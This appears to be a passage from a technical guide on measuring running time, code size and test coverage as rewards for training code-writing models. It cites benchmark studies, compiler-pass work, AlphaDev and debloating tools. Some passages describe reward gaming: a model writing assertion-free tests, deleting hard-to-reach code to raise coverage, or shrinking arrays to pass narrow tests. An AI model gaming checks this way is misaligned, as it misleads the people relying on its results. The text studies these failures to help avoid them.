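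The comparison with the baseline is fair only if both programs run on the same machine, with the same inputs and compiler settings. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* compiled every program with a high optimisation setting, so that only gains beyond the compiler's own counted. Alternating runs of the two programs also helps, because any gradual slowdown of the machine then affects both about equally.

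Taking the arithmetic mean of several speedups can show an improvement where there is none. If one of two identical programs happens to take twice as long as the other, the measured speedup is 2 or 0.5, depending on which one was slow. The arithmetic mean of those two values is 1.25, while their geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1.

### Random noise

*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* used Hyperfine, a precise timing tool, to time 500 pairs of identical programs against each other. The average measured speedup was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The spurious 1.91 speedup that Chambon and colleagues quote describes only the top 5% of pairs. Public timing records can be even less reliable. In CodeNet, the archive of competition programs used to build the dataset, two submissions of the same code differed in recorded runtime by a factor of 2.44.

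Repetition reduces random errors. If single timings have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and their errors are independent, the average of $n$ timings has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the standard deviation of run times is 3%, averaging nine runs reduces the standard error to 1%. Detecting a 1% difference between two programs at twice its standard error requires about 72 runs of each, which takes 24 minutes in total if each run lasts ten seconds.

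Timing errors in repeated runs may not be independent. If another job occupies the machine for a minute, it slows every run in that minute, and averaging those runs doesn't remove the error. Spreading the runs over a longer period reduces the error more than adding runs back to back.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same in every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, found such errors in a routine test of whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs at its O3 setting than at O2, which applies fewer optimisations. They used 12 C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, and varied two things that should not matter: link order, which is the order in which a build tool joins the separately compiled pieces of a program, and the total size of the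 environment variables, which are settings that Unix copies into memory when a program starts.

Across 33 link orders of a program called perlbench, the measured effect of O3 ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. For another program, lbm, changing the size of an unused environment variable moved the result from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. Five runs per setting gave narrow confidence intervals, which showed that the results were repeatable, so more runs would only have made a misleading result look more certain.

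The cause is the position of data in memory. The environment variables come before the stack, the area that holds a function's local variables, so a longer environment shifts all of them. Caches and other parts of the processor work on blocks of addresses, and a shift can split data across two blocks or assign two items to the same place. Mytkowicz and colleagues confirmed this by fixing the stack's starting address. The effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of memory.

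Typical effects were smaller than these examples. The median gap between a program's best and worst link order was 2% on an Intel Core 2 processor and 8% on an older Pentium 4. A bias of this size is irrelevant to a 300-fold speedup, but the median improvement reported in the surveyed research papers was only 10%. Averaging over many programs did not solve the problem, since the suite's average still varied by 7% across 66 setups.

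To remedy this, they randomised the setup. They timed perlbench three times under each of 484 combinations of link order and environment size, and estimated the speedup from O3 at 1.007 ± 0.003. The processors they used are old, and the exact percentages will not carry over to new ones, but current processors still rely on caches and address-dependent shortcuts.

Curtsinger and Berger (2013) point out in *STABILIZER* that running the same compiled program repeatedly tests only one memory layout. Rewriting a function changes its length and moves the code after it, so a candidate differs from the reference in layout as well as logic, and ordinary timing cannot separate their effects.

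Stabilizer changes a program's memory layout while it runs. Every half second it moves functions to new random addresses and changes the gaps between their stack areas. It also places newly allocated data at random positions. A one-minute run therefore samples about 120 code layouts, and its total time reflects their average. Such averages tend to follow a normal distribution, which lets researchers use standard statistical tests. Stabilizer increased running time by a median of 6.7%, but this does not favour either version of the program being compared because both run under it.

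Curtsinger and Berger used it on 18 programs compiled with LLVM. The O3 setting made a statistically significant difference to nine of them, three of which became slower. Across the whole suite, a difference as large as the one they measured would arise about 26% of the time if O3 had no effect, so they could not distinguish its average benefit from noise. Some individual programs may well have gained.

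Stabilizer works best for long-running compiled programs. A test that lasts a tenth of a second ends before the first reshuffle, so the harness would have to run it many times to sample many layouts.

### Picking the fastest of many candidates

Timing errors do more damage when a harness keeps only the best result. Suppose a model writes sixteen candidates, all exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measured time has a random error with a standard deviation of 3%. The errors average zero over the sixteen, but the candidate with the luckiest error wins. For normally distributed errors, its expected apparent gain is

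$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{16})\right] \approx 1.77\,\sigma = 1.77 \times 3\% \approx 5.3\%.$$

The gain grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with repeated timing:

| Equally fast candidates | Apparent gain of the best, one timing each | With nine timings averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 3.2% |

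Curtsinger and Berger point out the same problem in statistical testing. They ran 36 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, so they would expect 1.8 false alarms even if no optimisation worked.

Timing the winner again removes the part of its apparent speedup that came from random timing noise, as long as the harness reports only the new measurement. Noise in the second round is independent of the noise in the first, so the expected gain from noise returns to zero. A favourable memory layout, however, is part of the compiled program and recurs on every rerun, so the second round also needs new layouts.

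Selection can also miss real improvements. If one of the sixteen candidates is truly 2% faster than the rest, it measures fastest only about one time in six.

During training, a program that measures faster by chance is rewarded for it. When all the programs in a GRPO group are equally fast, timing noise alone determines which ones score above the average. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so even very small noise produces full-sized advantages. Over many groups, symmetrical errors don't push the model in a consistent direction, so they mainly slow learning.

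Measurement noise pushes training in a consistent direction when the scoring rule treats lucky and unlucky measurements differently. Suppose a candidate earns a bonus only if it measures at least 5% faster than the baseline. A program with no real gain and 3% noise earns the bonus about 5% of the time. An equally fast program whose running time varies more, giving 6% noise, earns it about 20% of the time. Training on this bonus would favour programs with more variable running times, even though they are no faster.

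Systems that keep the fastest program so far and ask a model to improve on it have a similar weakness. If a lucky measurement makes the stored program look 5% faster than it is, a successor that is truly 3% faster can appear slower. Reporting rules can also add false gains. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* counts any incorrect or slower candidate as a speedup of 1, since a user could keep the original. The rule does no harm there because the study timed its programs in a repeatable simulator. On a real machine with 3% noise in the speedups, a large set of programs with no real change would show an average speedup of 1.012 under that rule.

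### Making competition programs slow enough to time

Chambon and colleagues had to deal with most of these problems before a model could learn anything useful from running time. They took their problems, which the models solved in Python, from DeepMind Code Contests, a collection of programming-contest tasks with human solutions. Its original tests averaged 0.088 seconds, and 95% of them finished within 0.145 seconds. The researchers describe a measured time as

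$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}(1+\varepsilon_{\text{mult}})+\varepsilon_{\text{add}}.$$

Timing errors can grow with the length of the run, as when a processor runs 5% slow, or stay fixed, as when the system takes 50 milliseconds longer to start a program. That delay adds 57% to a run of 0.088 seconds but only 4% to one of 1.3 seconds.

One simulation compared pairs of solutions in which one was 20% slower on average. On short tests with additive noise of around 100 milliseconds, checking which solution met a time limit identified the faster one only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Choosing the solution that was faster on more tests worked better, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. Both methods were more accurate with longer tests.

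They therefore built slower tests. A language model read each problem and one correct human solution, then wrote a small program to generate inputs, including large ones. Human solutions supplied the expected outputs, and at least two had to agree on every output in a batch of 15. The average running time rose to 0.334 seconds, and the share of tests lasting more than a second rose from 0.4% to 6.9%. Most of the increase in the average came from a minority of long tests, and the median test still took only 0.099 seconds.

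The problems also had to pass a rule about spread. For each test, the researchers averaged the running times of the correct human solutions. They then kept a problem only if

$$\frac{Q_3-Q_1}{\text{median}} \ge 0.3,$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values that cut off the fastest and slowest quarters of the tests. If those values are 0.08 and 0.14 seconds and the median is 0.10, the spread is 0.6 and the problem passes. Of 2,723 cleaned problems, 1,302 passed. With any one category of the original tests, at most 3.8% of the problems they checked would have done so.

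The rule uses variation between tests rather than between solutions, because differences between solutions depend on who happened to submit them. However, a problem can pass just because larger inputs take longer to read, even if no better algorithm exists. Still, the rule selected more useful problems. For one reward, training on problems that failed the rule cut the rate of correct solutions that ranked in the fastest 30% by 43.5%.

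Changing the tests also made a simple speed reward more effective. With the same reward formula, the share of a smaller model's answers that were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions rose from 18.9% with the original tests to 21.7% with the slower ones. The share of correct answers fell from 44.9% to 43.1%, a trade-off discussed in "Combining correctness and speed into one reward".

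Where the programs ran mattered even more. Chambon and colleagues first timed code on the machines running the training. When they reran unchanged code there, its rank among the human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average, enough to move a program from the 30th percentile to the 71st. They tried to predict reliable times from these local ones, but the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

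They moved the timing to a separate group of machines that isolated each run. On these machines, a solution's score under their chosen ranking method varied by about 3 points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average.

The remaining source of error was the timing service, which had become faster or slower since the human solutions' times were recorded, as its load and software changed. The researchers corrected for this drift by multiplying the stored times by one number and adding another. The rank correlation between stored and fresh measurements, which is 1 when both give the same order, rose from 0.54 to 0.96. This correction cannot reorder times taken under the same conditions, so the improvement must come from putting times from different conditions on a common scale. The researchers also discarded results more than 30 updates old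 during training.

### Substitutes for the clock

A harness can also avoid timing noise by measuring simulated time, which repeats exactly. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* ran its programs in gem5, a detailed processor simulator, configured to resemble an Intel Skylake chip. One of its models, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, achieved an average speedup of 3.02 with one attempt per program and 6.86 with the best of eight. On a noisy machine, some of that rise could have come from picking candidates whose measured times were low by chance.

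But simulation is slow. Labelling the dataset took more than 42.8 million simulations, and the researchers dropped tests that would have taken over two minutes. Such a limit tends to remove the large inputs on which a better algorithm helps most. The simulated times also come from a model of one processor, so a rewrite that is faster there may not be faster on another chip.

Perfect repeatability does not remove the bias from memory layout either. Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated some of their experiments in m5, a forerunner of gem5. For the compression program bzip2, the apparent speedup from O3 ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 depending on link order. By inspecting the simulator's workings, they found that this happened because the program ran faster when one heavily used loop fitted into a single cache line, the block of memory that a cache loads at once.

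A less resource-intensive option is to count the instructions that a program executes. For a simple deterministic program, the count hardly changes from run to run, and neither other jobs on the machine nor memory layout affects it much. In one experiment by Mytkowicz and colleagues, changing only the size of the environment variables often changed a tiny loop's running time by about a third, and once by almost 300%, even though the loop executed the same instructions throughout.

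Instruction counts are stable because they ignore how long each instruction takes. Adding two numbers already in the processor takes about one clock cycle, while fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds. A program that adds up a large table row by row and one that does so column by column may execute the same number of instructions, yet differ several-fold in speed because only one reads neighbouring memory in order. A reward based on instruction count would give both programs the same score, and could even score a few slow instructions higher than many fast ones. Chambon and colleagues reject instruction counts as a training signal because they diverge from actual running time.

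A harness can also estimate how running time grows with input size. If the time is roughly proportional to $n^k$, two measurements give

$$k = \frac{\log(T_2/T_1)}{\log(n_2/n_1)}.$$

If a program takes 10 milliseconds for 1,000 items and 40 for 2,000, doubling the input quadruples the time, so $k = 2$. If one timing is 10% too high and the other 10% too low, the estimate of $k$ is wrong by 0.29. Comparing 1,000 items with 64,000 reduces that error to 0.05, because the real change in time is much larger than the noise.

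The exponent is fairly independent of the machine, but it leaves out constant factors. A rewrite that is five times faster at every size has the same $k$ as the original. Similar growth rates are also hard to tell apart. Between 1,000 and 64,000 items, a program whose time grows as $n \log n$ has an apparent exponent of 1.11, close to the exponent of 1 for linear growth. Each estimate needs several runs, some of them long, which can make the method too slow to use during training.

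### Choosing the workload

Even perfectly accurate timing measures speed only on the inputs tested. Suppose a program spends 50 milliseconds starting up and then compares each of $n$ items with every other, which takes $n^2$ nanoseconds. One candidate cuts 5 milliseconds from the start-up. Another leaves the start-up unchanged but replaces the comparisons with a better algorithm that takes $10\,n\log_2 n$ nanoseconds.

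| Program | 1,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 51 ms | 10,050 ms |
| Shorter start-up | 46 ms, speedup 1.11 | 10,045 ms, speedup 1.00 |
| Better algorithm | 50.1 ms, speedup 1.02 | 67 ms, speedup 151 |

The better algorithm is 151 times as fast as the reference on large inputs, but its effect on small inputs is too small to distinguish from the 3% noise in the timings. The start-up trick gives a visible speedup only on small inputs, so a model trained only on small tests would learn to trim start-up and input handling.

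Much of what Chambon and colleagues' models learned was of this kind, even with the slower tests. The researchers compared the fastest solutions from a model trained for speed with those from a model trained only for correctness, and used a third language model to classify the differences. In 47% of the classified pairs, the speed-trained model's solution was faster because it read input or wrote output more quickly. In 13%, it was faster because its running time appeared to grow more slowly with input size. These shares are rough, since 22% of the speed wins could not be classified and the third model often misidentified the faster program.

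A workload that is too narrow can also reward a program for doing less than the task requires. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* examined 120 of its best model's optimised programs by hand. In 10 of them, the accurately measured speedup came from reserving smaller arrays. Such a program is wrong if its arrays are too small for the largest inputs the task allows, but the tests contained no input that showed this. Adding the largest allowed inputs would test whether the program still works on them and how much of the speedup remains.

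The reward also depends on how the harness combines the test times. Suppose there are ten tests of 0.1 seconds and one of 9 seconds. If the harness adds up the times, the long test accounts for 90% of the total, and a candidate that halves the time of all the others cuts the total by only 5%. If it averages the speedups of the individual tests, the ten short tests account for most of the score and most of the noise. Adding up the times suits a service whose owner pays for total processor time, provided the mix of tests matches the mix of real requests. Averaging the speedups suits a library whose users each care about a different input.

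## Measuring code size

A compiler normally produces the same file every time it compiles the same source code, so a program's size has none of the noise that makes running time hard to measure. But "size" can mean the lines or tokens of source code, the number of instructions in the compiler's intermediate representation (IR), the bytes in the compiled file, or the number of instructions the processor executes during a run. A change can reduce one of these and increase another.

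### One loop, four sizes

Both of these loops add up 1,000 numbers:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++)         // original
    s += a[i];

for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i += 4) {    // unrolled by four
    s += a[i];
    s += a[i + 1];
    s += a[i + 2];
    s += a[i + 3];
}
```

Unrolling repeats the loop's body, so the program updates and tests its counter 250 times instead of 1,000. A third version could also keep four separate totals and add them at the end. The table gives hand counts for the loops alone, in simple machine code for an Intel-type processor. The last row assumes the processor can start four instructions per clock cycle, two of which can read memory.

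| | Original | Unrolled | Unrolled, four totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| IR instructions | 8 | 17 | 20 |
| Bytes of machine code | 16 | 28 | 29 |
| Instructions executed | 4,000 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Clock cycles, roughly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Unrolling cuts the number of executed instructions by 56% but saves no time, because each addition must still wait for the previous total. Keeping four separate totals removes most of that waiting and halves the time, although the number of executed instructions stays the same. The fastest version has the most bytes and the most IR instructions. If the compiler does the unrolling, the source code is two lines long in every version.

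Counting IR instructions and counting bytes of machine code can rank methods differently, because one IR instruction may become several machine instructions or be absorbed into another. *Idempotent Slices with Applications to Code-Size Reduction* (2026) compares methods of removing repeated code on 2,007 programs. On average, SBCR reduced the instruction count more than FMSA did (7.93% against 7.11%) but reduced bytes of machine code less (7.24% against 9.75%). Each average covers only the programs whose machine code that method made smaller, 29 for one method and 34 for the other, so some of the difference in ranking may come from the choice of programs.

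### Why size is a convenient reward

A harness can measure code size just by compiling the program. It needs no test inputs, isolated machine or repeated runs, and it can measure fragments that could not run by themselves. For one Meta project, described below, researchers compiled programs 28 billion times in about 21,000 processor-days, or 65 milliseconds per compilation.

Exact measurements also suit GRPO, because candidates of equal size earn equal rewards, while the measured times of equally fast candidates usually differ at random. Even a saving of one instruction is real. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose size over running time in *CompilerDream* for this reason, and noted that timing also has biases that further sampling cannot remove. Size matters in its own right on devices with little memory, but many researchers use it mainly because it is easy to measure. *GRACE* (2025) calls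 the IR count a "stable and reproducible proxy" for code size and evaluates speed separately.

### Choosing compiler passes

Compilers optimise a program by running passes over its IR, each of which makes one kind of change. The order matters. Suppose one pass works out that a condition is always false, and another deletes code that can never run. In that order, the two passes remove everything that depends on the condition. In the reverse order, the deleting pass runs too early to find anything. LLVM's -Oz setting applies a fixed list of passes that its developers chose to make programs small. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 45 passes in order from the 124 in one version of LLVM, so a better list may well exist for any particular program. A model can look for one as follows:

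1. The compiler translates the program into unoptimised IR.
2. The model receives the IR, or a summary such as its number of branches, and chooses passes and their order.
3. The compiler applies those passes.
4. Other software measures the result and compares it with the size under -Oz.

CompilerDream chooses passes one at a time. If $n_k$ is the number of IR instructions left after $k$ passes, pass number $k$ earns

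$$\text{reward}_k = \frac{n_{k-1}-n_k}{n_0-n_{\text{Oz}}},$$

where $n_0$ is the count for the unoptimised program and $n_{\text{Oz}}$ is the count under -Oz. If -Oz reduces a program from 1,000 instructions to 600, a pass that reduces it from 1,000 to 900 earns 100/400 = 0.25. The rewards for a whole list add up to 1 if the result matches -Oz, and to 1.05 if the final count is 580.

Most passes receive no reward. In one typical run, only 8 of 45 changed the count, although some of the others may have prepared the code for a later reduction. Deng and colleagues therefore spread each reward over several steps, so that a reward of 1 became 0.4 immediately, 0.24 at the next step, 0.144 at the one after, and so on. This gives credit to passes that came after the reduction rather than to those that may have prepared for it. But it also made the rewards easier to predict, which mattered because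 the system trained on a neural network's predictions of what the compiler would do. Smoothing improved the results on all eight sets of test programs.

To score a set of $m$ programs, the researchers ran the real compiler and took the geometric mean

$$R = \sqrt[m]{\frac{z_1}{a_1}\times\frac{z_2}{a_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{z_m}{a_m}},$$

where $z_i$ is the number of IR instructions in program $i$ under -Oz and $a_i$ is the number after the model's passes. A value above 1 means smaller than -Oz. Every program counts equally, whatever its size. If a model cuts one program from 100 instructions to 80 and enlarges another from 100,000 to 110,000, the score is 1.07, even though the two programs together have grown by 10%.

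On the 23 programs of the cBench collection, CompilerDream scored 1.068 with one list of passes per program, which means about 6.4% fewer instructions than -Oz. Nearly three hours of random search per program scored 1.062. However, the model had trained on 22 of those 23 programs. A version trained on competition programs, with fewer passes to choose from, scored 1.036 on cBench and 1.108 on a set of scientific programs. On Linux code and a library of numerical routines, it scored slightly below 1, which is worse than -Oz.

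In *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read the IR itself and write a whole list of passes. The model learned by imitation, without a reward. A random search tried an average of 4,877 lists per program, other software removed the passes that made no difference, and the model learned to copy the list that gave the smallest file. The researchers measured size in bytes, counting machine code and the starting values of variables.

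On MiBench, a collection of programs for embedded devices, the larger of two models produced files 4.88% smaller than -Oz did, but 12% of its files were larger than the -Oz versions. Compiling each program both ways and keeping the smaller file raised the saving to 5.26%. File sizes are exact, so keeping the smaller file cannot create a false gain the way picking the best of several timings can.

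Researchers began training these language models with reinforcement learning in 2025. In *Compiler-R1*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a reward that combined a bonus for a correctly formatted answer with the reduction in instruction count from the unoptimised program. They preferred this baseline to -Oz because more answers earn a reward. For example, a list of passes that cuts 1,000 instructions to 620 earns something even if -Oz reaches 600. Under GRPO, however, the two baselines give the same advantages if only size varies between the answers, because each baseline is fixed for a given program and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

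The paper's best model produced code with an average of 8.46% fewer IR instructions than -Oz across seven program collections, taking about 26 seconds per program. OpenTuner, a conventional search tool, reached a 6.09% reduction in 200 seconds. A 22% reduction on one collection raised the model's average; the other six averaged 6.1%. The model could also call a search tool when its first list of compiler passes failed to beat -Oz, so the reduction is not all due to the model itself.

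*AwareCompiler* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) added a knowledge base that includes passes that had worked on similar programs. Its best model reduced the IR count by 30.03% from unoptimised code, but -Oz alone achieved 29.98%. Two larger versions of the model did worse than -Oz, at 27.86% and 29.47%. GPT-5, given a few examples in its prompt and no special training, achieved 12.91%. Training clearly helped, but the best model practically tied with a setting that every LLVM user already has. Removing the bonus for correct formatting lowered the best model's reduction to 8.02%, a bigger drop than when the reward for size was removed (to 12.50%).

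Some newer systems do not optimise for size alone. *ECCO* (2026) prompts a model for the passes that minimise execution cycles, *AutoPass* (2026) uses a limited number of run-time measurements, and *MileStone* (2026) balances execution time, size and energy.

In pass selection, the compiler makes all the changes to the code. Its developers designed the passes to preserve behaviour, so nobody has to compare every candidate's outputs with the reference program's. But unusual pass orders can expose compiler bugs. Cummins and colleagues tried the best pass lists from their search on 164 small programs with tests, and 9.85% of the lists caused errors during compilation or execution. A search for the smallest file may even favour such lists, since a bug that deletes necessary code also makes the file smaller.

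*The New Compiler Stack* (2026) distinguishes models that choose compiler passes from models that write the optimised code themselves. When a model writes the code, the compiler doesn't protect against changes in the program's behaviour, so each rewrite needs tests or a checker such as Alive2. Cummins and colleagues also trained their model to predict the code that the compiler would produce from a given list of passes. At its best, 95.6% of its output compiled and 20% matched the compiler's exactly. Some of the rest may also have been correct, but each program would need a separate check. For practical use, the researchers therefore take only the list of passes from the model.

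### AlphaDev: length as a proxy for speed

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used program length instead of running time, and measured when this works. Their system, AlphaDev, searched for short sorting routines in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Larger sorting functions call these routines many times, so small savings add up.

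AlphaDev builds a program one instruction at a time and runs it on test sequences after each addition. The reward combines the correctness of the outputs with either a penalty for program length or the measured running time. A neural network predicts which instructions are promising, and a tree search explores what could follow them. AlphaDev adapts this method from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

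Mankowitz and colleagues used the length penalty for routines that sort exactly three, four or five numbers. These routines have no branches, so a program's length equals the number of instructions it executes. To test whether length was a good proxy for running time, they timed correct programs of different lengths. The correlation between the two was between 0.98 and 1.00 for routines sorting three to seven numbers.

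AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the human version's 28. In one case, it saved an instruction by using a fact that an earlier step had established. The human version calculated the minimum of A, B and C at a point where B could not be greater than C, so the minimum of A and B was enough.

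Code length was no longer a reliable proxy for execution time in routines that sort *up to* a given number of items. These routines contain branches, so each run skips some instructions, and a longer program can execute fewer instructions than a shorter one. The correlation between length and execution time fell to 0.65 for up to three numbers and −0.02 for up to four. For up to five it was −0.68, meaning longer programs tended to be faster.

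The researchers switched to measured time for these routines. During training, they took 1,000 measurements across ten machines, each using 10,000 random inputs, and kept the fifth percentile because they assumed that most interference only adds time. AlphaDev also learned to predict running times, so fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated had to be measured. The resulting routines took 4–6% less time than the human versions. On a competition problem, a reward for short code would have scored a human's 13-instruction program above AlphaDev's 29-instruction program, which took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

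Testing every relative order checks a sorting routine of this kind completely, but requires 4,683 sequences for six numbers and 47,293 for seven. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that, for their branchless routines, sequences made only of zeros and ones are enough, reducing the totals to 64 and 128. If a routine left a 7 in front of a 3, it would also leave a 1 in front of a 0 when every input number above 5 was replaced with 1 and the others with 0. For a different task, decoding a compact number format, they tested only 80 common inputs, which is much weaker evidence.

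LLVM's C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. AlphaDev had found a 42-instruction routine for five numbers, but the library used one with 43 because it led to more efficient C++ code. The new routine sorted five numbers in up to 70% less time than the old one, but part of this gain came from removing branches, not from shortening the code. For arrays of more than 250,000 elements, the reported gain was about 1.7%, though it varied by processor and data type. On an Intel processor, sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers became 1.2% slower.

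### Removing code that no test runs

Debloating tools remove features that a particular user does not need, to save space and leave attackers less code to exploit. Chisel, a tool from 2018, searches for a smaller program by deleting part of the source code, compiling the rest and keeping the deletion if the result passes a set of tests. Those tests are its only specification. RAZOR works on compiled programs. According to *Is Less Really More?* (2019), it records which code runs during the tests, then uses rules of thumb to keep some related code that did not run.

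Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, compared such tools with careful manual work. Two people independently reduced each of 11 programs to one chosen function, such as creating a directory with given permissions, and their decisions agreed closely. If $G$ is the set of lines that they kept and $D$ the set that a tool kept, the tool's false removal rate is

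$$\frac{|G \setminus D|}{|G|} \times 100\%,$$

the share of necessary lines that it deleted. Chisel's average was 73% over the ten programs it could process in time. The people counted error handling as necessary, which raises the figure, but the examples show why they did:

- **Invalid arguments.** The original `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, stops with an error message if it receives too many file names. Chisel and a similar tool, Blade, removed this check, and the program could then loop forever.
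- **System failures.** Another tool removed the code with which `mkdir` reports that the system could not create a directory. Ordinary tests never make the disk fail, so adding more of them would not protect this code.
- **Simultaneous work.** Blade removed the locks that stop parallel threads in `sort` from changing the same data at once. Without locks, a program may fail only when the threads happen to run in an unlucky order.

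Testing a candidate can be dangerous. When Blade removed a safeguard from the file-deletion program `rm` and ran its tests, the modified program deleted a system directory in the container and crashed the debloating process.

Tools that analyse the code without running it avoid most of these failures but remove much less code. Bilal and colleagues tested three, which on average deleted 0–6% of the necessary functions and left in 66–85% of the unnecessary ones.

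Other evaluations also found many broken programs. *Lightweight, Multi-Stage, Compiler-Assisted Application Specialization* (2021) reports run-time problems in every program that Chisel had reduced. Brown, Meily and colleagues tried ten tools on 20 programs in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023), and only 13% of the attempts produced a program that behaved like the original in their tests. RAZOR's files were also 1–17% larger than the originals on average, even though less of their code could run, because RAZOR adds the reduced program to the file and disables the old code without deleting it.

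### Shorter source code as a goal

Refactoring means reorganising source code without changing what it does, usually to make later changes easier. It commonly involves removing repetition, which often shortens the code but can also lengthen it. Suppose the same 20-token calculation appears in three places. Moving it into a function might take 25 tokens for the function and 4 for each call, which reduces the total from 60 to 37. For a 10-token calculation that appears twice, a 15-token function and two 4-token calls would raise the total from 20 to 23.

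Compression gives a more general version of this measure, known as minimum description length. For several programs that share a library, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library}),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits and each program's length assumes that the library is already known. A language model can supply the lengths. A token to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 costs about 10. Shortening a variable's name from `total_price` to `x` saves characters, but may raise this score if the model did not expect `x`. The score therefore discourages some kinds of cryptic code that a character count would reward. It also depends on the language model, and code that is easy to predict can still be badly organised.

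Code that scores low on either measure is not necessarily easier to maintain. Two parts of a shop's software may calculate delivery charges the same way for unrelated reasons. Merging them shortens the program, but if only one rule later changes, a programmer has to separate them again or add a special case. Comparisons between existing projects are also hard to interpret, because larger programs usually do more and so have more places for faults.

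The debloating results show that shorter source code can be worse when the removed lines handled errors. Brown and colleagues note that programmers can still apply ordinary patches to debloated source code, while debloated binaries are difficult to modify. Researchers could test maintainability directly by having programmers make the same changes to the original and shortened versions, then comparing how long they took and how many mistakes they made.

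## Measuring test coverage

Debloating tools can delete an error check because no test runs it. A coverage tool shows such gaps in advance. It records which parts of a program run during a test suite and reports

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{parts that the tests execute}}{\text{parts that tests could execute}} \times 100\%.$$

The parts can be lines, branches or conditions, and the choice matters even for a function with a six-line body:

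```python
def delivery_fee(weight, express):
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    fee = 4
    if weight > 10 or express:
        fee = 9
    return fee
```

Line coverage counts the lines that run. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so two `if` statements make four branches. Condition coverage counts the true and false outcomes of each condition within a decision. This function has three conditions (`weight <= 0`, `weight > 10` and `express`), which make six outcomes. The table shows how the three measures rise as a test suite grows one call at a time.

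| Calls in the suite | Lines | Branches | Condition outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery_fee(12, False)` | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| plus `delivery_fee(0, False)` | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| plus `delivery_fee(3, False)` | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| plus `delivery_fee(3, True)` | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

After two calls, every line has run, but the function has never returned its basic fee of 4. Branch coverage shows this gap because the second `if` condition has never been false. After three calls, condition coverage still shows that no test has included express delivery.

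### Full coverage without a single check

This test makes all four calls and reaches 100% on all three measures:

```python
def test_delivery_fee():
    delivery_fee(12, False)
    delivery_fee(3, False)
    delivery_fee(3, True)
    try:
        delivery_fee(0, False)
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The test contains no assertions, the statements that compare a result with an expected value. It still passes if someone changes the 9 to 900, or if the function stops rejecting a weight of zero. It fails only if one of the first three calls crashes or the last one raises the wrong kind of error.

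To detect a fault, a test has to run the faulty code with values that make it misbehave, the wrong value has to reach something observable, and an assertion has to check it. Coverage measures only whether the code ran. If 40% of the lines never run, no test can detect a fault confined to those lines, so low coverage is strong evidence of a weak suite. High coverage is only weak evidence of a good one, because the tests may not meet any of the other requirements.

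### Auditing tests and rewarding them

Coverage is useful for auditing a correctness gate. Suppose a candidate adds a faster routine for lists of more than 1,000 items, but the tests use lists of ten. Every test passes without running the new routine. The project's overall coverage may still be 95%, so the audit has to check whether the tests run the changed lines. It should also check whether they run the lines in the reference program that the candidate removed, since coverage of the new version can't include a deleted check. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark described in "Speeding up whole software projects", uses coverage to choose its tests. Gaps found in the audit can be fixed with more inputs and better comparisons of outputs (see "Checking that the new program gives the same outputs").

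Using coverage as a reward is riskier. A model that writes tests can earn the full reward with calls like the four above. If it can also edit the program, it can raise the percentage by deleting code that is hard to reach. The calls with weights of 12 and 3 run five of the six lines in `delivery_fee`, or 83%. Removing the weight check leaves four lines, and the same calls run all of them. Coverage rises to 100% even though the tests execute fewer lines, and the function now returns a fee for a parcel of negative weight. Keeping the program fixed while the model writes tests prevents this, but the model can still omit assertions.

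### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults. It works as follows:

1. Run the test suite on the original program and confirm that every test passes.
2. Make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
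4. Calculate the mutation score, the number of killed mutants divided by the total.

The table applies this to `delivery_fee`. Both suites make the same four calls, but one also checks the results.

| Mutant | Calls without checks | Calls with checks |
|---|---|---|
| `weight <= 0` becomes `weight < 0` | survives | killed |
| `weight > 10` becomes `weight >= 10` | survives | survives |
| `or` becomes `and` | survives | killed |
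| `fee = 4` becomes `fee = 5` | survives | killed |
| `fee = 9` becomes `fee = 10` | survives | killed |
| Mutation score | 0% | 80% |

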